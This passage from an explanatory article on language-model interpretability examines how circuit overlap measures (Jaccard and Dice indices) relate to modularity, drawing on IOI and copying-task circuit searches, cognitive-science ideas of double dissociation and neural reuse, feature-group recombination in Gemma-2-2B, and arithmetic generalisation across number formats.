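The removal results also make it unlikely that the two IOI circuits are independent routes to the answer. Removing one circuit leaves 93% of the other's edges in place, yet accuracy falls to about 46%. Either the few shared edges are essential or the remaining edges interfere. The first explanation is plausible, since removing just two core edges breaks the task. Removing any circuit that contains two of those edges would therefore probably break the task, whatever other edges the circuit contains.

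The test for success is also narrow, because a circuit only has to score the right name above one wrong name. In Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep, a stricter test gave a higher minimum similarity. The least similar pair of circuits had an index of 0.06 when circuits had to get only the IOI answer right, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's full output distribution. Removing the edges unique to each circuit from an otherwise intact model would test more directly whether the model uses both circuits.

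If searches for one task can return circuits that share only 4% of their edges, low edge overlap between the circuits for two tasks doesn't show that the tasks use different mechanisms.

### Circuits that vary with the prompts

The circuit found for a task can also vary with the prompts used to find it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines this with a copying task in which the model is given a series of words, such as A B C D, then later A B C, and should continue with D. The researchers built four datasets from words of different frequencies in the training data, from rare to common, and a fifth from a mixture. They ran ACDC on three sets of prompts for each dataset in five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

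| Model | Edge Jaccard index, same word group | Edge Jaccard index, different word groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

The gap is reliably above zero in every model, so word frequency affects which edges ACDC selects. But the gap is tiny compared with the variation between repeated searches. A researcher who saw only the 0.366 for Pythia-1.4B might conclude that rare and common words need largely different circuits.

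Interventions show that edges found in only one group's circuit also improve accuracy on the other groups. When the researchers added these edges to the edges common to all five circuits, the average gain in accuracy on the other groups was 81–97% of the gain on the group the edges came from. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in at least three of the five circuits performed almost as well as the full circuits.

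That conclusion depends on testing individual edges. When the researchers kept every output of the nodes in the common core, instead of only the selected edges, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. Testing whole nodes can therefore make an incomplete circuit look nearly complete.

To check that the method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to answer either by copying from the prompt or by recalling a memorised table, depending on the first token. Separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall relied on MLP blocks. Circuits for the same route had an average Jaccard index of 0.789, while circuits for different routes had 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes. Edges specific to one route gave no benefit on the other. Differences between real tasks will usually be less clear-cut than in this test.

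Circuits made of features also vary between prompts. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs that explain a probe's score for a concept instead of the model's next token, using 100 prompts each for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B. The graphs differed between prompts about the same concept, but the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The researchers see these features as a common core. However, a feature that appears in only one or two prompts can't predict much across 100, so choosing the best predictors already favours common features.

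Graphs for truthfulness and reasoning had a Jaccard index below 0.07 at every combination of layers. Palit and colleagues conclude that even closely related concepts use largely separate features, but they describe this overlap as well within the low range they found for a single concept. The low index therefore can't show that the features for truthfulness and reasoning differ more than the features for two prompts about truthfulness.

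Their ablations are more informative. For toxicity, they compared the graph for the probe's score with the graph for the next token on the same prompts. On average, the two graphs shared about 166 features, an overlap index of roughly 0.24. Removing the features found only in the probe's graph cut the toxicity score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Removing those found only in the token's graph always changed the token but barely affected the score. These results show that the low overlap reflected a difference in function here, which the index alone could not establish.

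### Repeated searches as the baseline

In practice, researchers should judge the overlap between two tasks against the ceiling: the overlap between repeated searches on one task. If $J_{\text{between}}$ is the index for two tasks, $J_{\text{within}}$ is the index for repeated searches, and $J_0$ is the index expected from set size alone, one way to express the comparison is

$$r = \frac{J_{\text{between}} - J_0}{J_{\text{within}} - J_0}$$

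A value near 1 means that the circuits for the two tasks differ no more than two circuits for the same task do. A value near 0 means that they share little more than their sizes alone would produce. $r$ is about 0.11 for the copying and recall routes and about 0.95 for different word groups in Pythia-1.4B, even though the raw index for the word groups is only 0.366.

The repeated searches should use new prompts and, where the method involves chance, new random starting values, but no overlap penalty. For IOI, the penalised index of 0.041 shows how different two successful circuits can be, while the ordinary index of 0.185 shows how different they tend to be without the penalty.

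Researchers can also reduce noise before comparing tasks by running several searches per task and keeping only the edges that most searches select. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

Even when $r$ is near 1, the shared components may do different jobs in the two tasks. Researchers can measure cross-task faithfulness to test whether the circuits are interchangeable. To compare what an individual head does in each task, they can apply the same change to it during both tasks and measure how later components respond, as Mohapatra and Bassett did.

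## What overlap does and does not show about modularity

Researchers have used overlap figures to argue both for and against modularity in language models. Han and colleagues concluded from neuron overlap that models have a modular architecture, while Hanna and colleagues found no common language region among edges. These conclusions are hard to compare, partly because "modular" can mean several things and overlap is good evidence for only some of them.

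### Four meanings of "modular"

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the term standard in psychology with a 1983 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), Fodor listed nine marks of a module and treated one of them, informational encapsulation, as more or less essential. An encapsulated system can use only its input and the information it stores itself. For example, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. The lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because that knowledge doesn't reach the system that estimates length.

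Later writers relaxed the definition. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in cognition*, define modules by functional specialisation instead of encapsulation. By their standard, neurons that mainly serve grammar could form a module even if they use information from across the model.

Four claims are relevant to language models:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What overlap adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
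| Parts have dense connections inside and sparse ones outside | The share of possible connections that carry an effect, within and between parts | Very little |
| Damage is selective | Cross-ablation in both directions, with matched controls | A prediction about which ablations will do damage |
| Parts can be recombined | Parts found in different tasks work together in a new combination | Candidates for reusable parts |
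| Parts work without one another's information | Changing what one part represents leaves the other's output the same | Nothing |

Two circuits can share no nodes whether or not they are modular, in the sense of having dense connections within each circuit and sparse connections between them. Suppose the circuits for two tasks have 50 nodes each and don't overlap. If 40% of the possible edges within each circuit carry a measurable effect but only 2% of those between them do, the circuits are modular. If 40% of the possible edges between them also carry a measurable effect, they aren't.

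Encapsulation is even harder to infer from overlap, because every component in a transformer reads from the same residual stream. The architecture allows a physics neuron to respond to information about a person's mood, so researchers have to test whether it does.

In *Neural reuse*, the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson (2010) distinguishes functional modularity, in which a system has subsystems that can change separately, from anatomical modularity, in which each subsystem also has its own small, dedicated piece of hardware. Overlap bears most directly on anatomical modularity, the narrower idea, because if two tasks need the same components, neither has those components to itself.

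That conclusion applies only to the unit compared. Li and Subramani found that whole MLP blocks overlap heavily, but the neurons inside those blocks could still be specialised.

### Double dissociation

Cross-ablation resembles a method that neuropsychologists use with brain-damaged patients. If damage impairs task B but spares task A, B may simply be harder. A double dissociation, in which one patient loses A but keeps B and another shows the reverse, rules out that explanation.

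In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria describes two patients with reading problems. One could read all regular words and made-up words but only 47% of irregular words. The other could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Many researchers infer from such cases that readers have one module for known words and another for spelling rules.

The best-known objection is that a system without separate modules can produce the same pattern. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, trained a single network to form the past tense of regular verbs, such as "like", and of exceptions, such as "take". They then trained it again with two different impairments:

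| Condition | Regular verbs correct | Exceptions correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No impairment | 100% | 100% |
| 80% of connections removed before training | 75% | 22% |
| Regular ending hidden 60% of the time during training | 38% | 97% |

A network with few connections has trouble learning exceptions because they depend on particular combinations of sounds. Hiding the "-ed" ending removes the evidence for the regular rule. The same network handles both rules and exceptions, although a researcher who saw only the scores might infer a separate module for each.

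These impairments acted during learning, so they differ from ablating a trained language model. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) damaged a small network after training it to pronounce words by way of their meaning. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they relied more on "clean-up" connections, which turn a rough meaning into an exact one. Abstract words relied more on the direct connections from spelling. Damage to the clean-up connections mainly impaired concrete words, and damage to the direct connections mainly impaired abstract ones.

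Bullinaria accepts Plaut's result but argues that the disagreement is mostly about whether to call the two damaged places modules. The two places do have different functions, but neither function is "concrete words" or "abstract words", which is what a researcher would infer from the pattern of errors. Similarly, neurons that matter more to physical reasoning than to grammar may perform some operation that physics questions require more often.

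Some double dissociations are even weaker evidence of modularity, because they can arise when both tasks depend on one resource. Suppose a model scores 80 on task A and 60 on task B with 60% of the resource left, but 20 on A and 40 on B with 30% left. The model does better on A after the lighter damage and better on B after the heavier damage, but only because the tasks decline at different rates. The heavier damage is worse for both. Researchers can rule this out by checking that each ablation hurts its own task more than the other ablation does.

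Chance can also produce apparent double dissociations. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism in which the effects of random lesions form a bell curve. Among many lesions, a few at one tail happen to harm mainly one task, and a few at the other tail harm mainly the other.

Neither objection undermines the results from Han and colleagues. They chose the neurons before measuring the damage and averaged over 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks in six models. Tasks in each domain also lost more accuracy when that domain's neurons were ablated than when other domains' neurons were, although the evidence was weak for social reasoning.

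Plaut's objection still applies, and Bullinaria discusses another. The visual cortex contains a continuous map of the visual field, so damage in two places can cause opposite blind spots even though no natural boundary separates those places. Language models might likewise arrange tasks along a continuum, and the four domains might be widely spaced samples from it. Adding intermediate tasks, such as physics problems that require arithmetic, would show whether overlap falls gradually or drops sharply at a boundary.

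The selective damage is therefore good evidence of functional specialisation, but it doesn't show that the domains work in isolation. Han and colleagues suggest that language neurons in early layers parse the input for the reasoning systems. Their example is predicting the end of a detective novel, which may require deduction and an understanding of both motives and the path of a bullet. Separate neurons could keep these computations from interfering with one another, but the model would still have to combine the results.

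### Neural reuse

Anderson's theory of neural reuse is a different account of specialisation, in which evolution and development often put existing brain circuits to new uses without removing the old ones. A region may perform the same basic operation in many tasks, and the tasks differ in which regions work together. In a review of 1,469 brain-imaging experiments, Anderson found that a typical region of the cortex was active in nine of 11 domains, which included vision, emotion, language and mathematics.

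Anderson and Penner-Wilger (2012), in *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain*, describe a test of the theory that used node and edge overlap. The data came from 1,127 experimental tasks in ten domains. Each node was a brain region, and an edge joined two regions that were active together more often than chance would predict. The measure of overlap was Dice's coefficient:

$$D = \frac{2s}{n_1+n_2}$$

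where $s$ is the number of shared nodes or edges and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers in each network. It equals the overlap fraction when the networks are the same size.

| | Node overlap | Edge overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected if the brain is modular | Low | Low |
| Expected if every region serves every task | High | High |
| Expected under neural reuse | High | Low |
| Measured in the brain | 0.60 | 0.09 |
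| Random networks of the same size | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Domains shared more regions than random networks would, but fewer connections, as neural reuse predicts.

Circuits in language models also tend to share more nodes than edges. But Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in two circuits for a single task, IOI, so this pattern can't show that a model has rearranged its components for a different purpose. Edge overlap between tasks is usually above chance in language models, whereas it was below chance in the brain study. The comparison is loose, because an edge in the brain study means only that two regions tend to be active together.

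Not every shared component is an example of neural reuse. A mover head that copies a name in one task and a colour in another fits Anderson's theory of reuse well, because it performs one operation for two purposes. An MLP block that uses different neurons for each task does not fit the theory.

### Recombining concepts and relations

Researchers studied whether neural networks form modules without being designed to before current language models existed. Han and colleagues cite an image network that learned to recognise both faces and objects, and developed a specialised subnetwork for each. They also cite simple recurrent networks trained on several tasks, in which some groups of neurons were active during only one task.

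These are examples of specialisation, which doesn't guarantee that a network can reuse a part elsewhere. In 2020, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber looked for reusable parts by learning masks over a network's weights, and found that common types of network often failed to reuse their parts. Mondorf and colleagues later had some success combining circuits for string editing, but the combined circuits also restored more of the model than a single circuit did.

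Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tested recombination more directly. They asked whether Gemma-2-2B has separate groups of features for a concept, such as China, and a relation, such as "capital city", and whether the model can combine them freely.

To find the groups, they took the five most active sparse autoencoder features at each token in each layer. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt correlated above 0.9. They then removed any feature active on more than 1% of ordinary text, and treated each set of features that remained linked as a candidate group.

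In the main test, they set the groups for the prompt's concept and relation to zero and amplified the groups for a different pair. When a prompt asked for China's currency, for example, they amplified the groups for Nigeria and "language". The model then gave "English", Nigeria's official language, a probability of 96%.

| Task | New concept only | New relation only | Both new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
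| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer. If the two replacements succeeded or failed independently, both would succeed about 89% of the time for countries, very close to the measured 90%. The groups for countries and facts therefore seem to combine well. The verb groups don't, and most of their successes came from one relation, naming the verb's first letter.

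This is better evidence of recombination than an overlap figure, but the method favours a modular result. Leaving out features that are often active also leaves out much of what tasks would share, and Deng and colleagues report that disabling those features made the output incoherent. They also chose the groups partly by hand. For countries, they kept the groups whose removal changed the answer in the expected way, and for verbs they used groups specific to each verb and relation because these worked best.

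It is also unclear how much the groups add beyond their most influential features. Using only the most influential feature from each group still changed both the country and the fact 75% of the time. A stricter test would be to identify the Nigeria group without prompts about Nigeria's language, then combine it with a language group identified from prompts about other countries.

### Predicting the side effects of edits

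If two tasks share components, an edit made for one might damage the other. Deng and colleagues measured this by disabling each task's groups and testing all three tasks. The original model was always correct on these tests. When they tested the same task whose groups they had disabled, they used only other concepts and relations.

| Groups disabled | Accuracy on countries | Accuracy on translation | Accuracy on verbs |
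| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countries | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verbs | 73% | 64% | 63% |

Removing the country groups did little other damage. The slight loss on translation may come from information that countries and their languages have in common. Disabling the verb groups harmed every task, so the name "verb groups" is a poor guide to what else depends on them.

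Identifying shared attention heads can also help predict the side effects of disabling them. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* reports an experiment on Pythia-410M in which the researchers chose eight heads using only prompts made of repeated symbols. They then tested the model on ordinary sentences, where it had to judge which of two claims had more reports supporting it. Disabling the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

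The prediction can fail if a model has other ways to reach the right answer, which may be why silencing Pandey's shared heads barely changed Gemma-2-2B's factual accuracy.

The size of the unit matters when the edit changes a model's weights. Suppose an edit adds $uk^{\top}$ to the matrix through which an MLP block writes to the residual stream. On a prompt whose neuron activations in that block are $a$, the block's output changes by

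$$u\,(k^{\top}a)$$

If the edit involves only neurons that are inactive on another task's prompts, $k^{\top}a$ is zero and the edit has no direct effect on that task, even if both tasks depend on the block. If some of the neurons are active, the effect depends on how active they are and whether their contributions add up or cancel. Neuron overlap is therefore a better guide to side effects than block overlap, but it doesn't measure the size or sign of the change.

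### Predicting the transfer of training

Training on one task can also help or harm another. If $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the errors on tasks A and B, a small training step on A with learning rate $\eta$ changes the error on B by about

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B$$

The two gradients show how each task's error changes with each weight. If no weight affects both errors, the gradients' dot product is zero and training on A does not affect B. If some weights affect both, training on A helps B when the tasks require similar changes to those weights and harms B when they require opposite changes.

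Bullinaria trained a small network to read words aloud. Extra training on "dint" improved its reading of "tint", because the endings sound the same. Training on "pint" made its reading of "tint" worse, and training on "comb" had little effect. The network processes all these words through the same hidden layer, so a researcher can't tell which training will help just from knowing that the words share components.

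Han and colleagues suggest that models may develop specialised neurons partly because of the risk of harmful interference. They examined only finished models, though, so their experiments can't show that interference during training caused the separation. Comparing overlap with the effects of fine-tuning on each task would test how well overlap predicts transfer.

### Predicting accuracy on arithmetic in words

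The clearest evidence that overlap can predict behaviour comes from de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 base models 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, first in numerals and then in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each format, they used attribution patching to select the top 1% of MLP neurons.

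| Format | Median accuracy | Average Jaccard index with numerals | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numerals | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An index of 0.145 is well above the 0.005 expected for random sets, but it means that numerals and English words share only about a quarter of their top neurons. Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate, but 13 models give an imprecise estimate. If the models were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the English correlation would run from about 0.34 to 0.92. Several belong to the same family, so the uncertainty is probably greater.

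Low overlap might also be a result of the model's failure rather than its cause. The researchers scored neurons by their effect on whatever answer the model gave, because a model that is nearly always wrong has no working circuit for the right answer. The neurons identified for Italian are therefore mostly those that produce wrong answers, and these may differ from the neurons for correct arithmetic regardless of format.

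Their analysis of individual problems is more informative. For each problem in words, they added up the attribution scores of the neurons in the model's numeral circuit $S$:

$$\text{loading} = \sum_{u \in S} \text{score}_u$$

In 12 of the 13 models, English problems with higher loading were more likely to be answered correctly, with a median correlation of 0.38. Directly replacing the numeral circuit's activations gave similar results, so the relationship isn't just due to error in the estimated scores.

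Failure was easier to predict than success. Accuracy was close to zero when the loading was low, but a high loading only made the model more likely to be right, since it could still fail for other reasons, such as misreading a number word.

A developer could find a circuit in a format that a model handles well and use it to flag likely errors in a format it handles less well, without needing any correct answers. The model's uncertainty about its next token is a simpler warning sign that may work as well. In Llama-3.1-8B, this uncertainty explained 11.9% of the variation in correctness in English, compared with 11.0% for loading. In Spanish, the figures were 20.4% and 5.3%. Loading still added some information in all three languages.

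De Varda and colleagues say they can't yet explain why the method works or identify the computation the shared neurons perform. Problem difficulty may account for part of the relationship, since the model could be less likely both to engage the numeral circuit on a three-digit sum and to answer it correctly. Comparing problems with the same number of digits, terms and carries would help separate difficulty from the effect of sharing a circuit.
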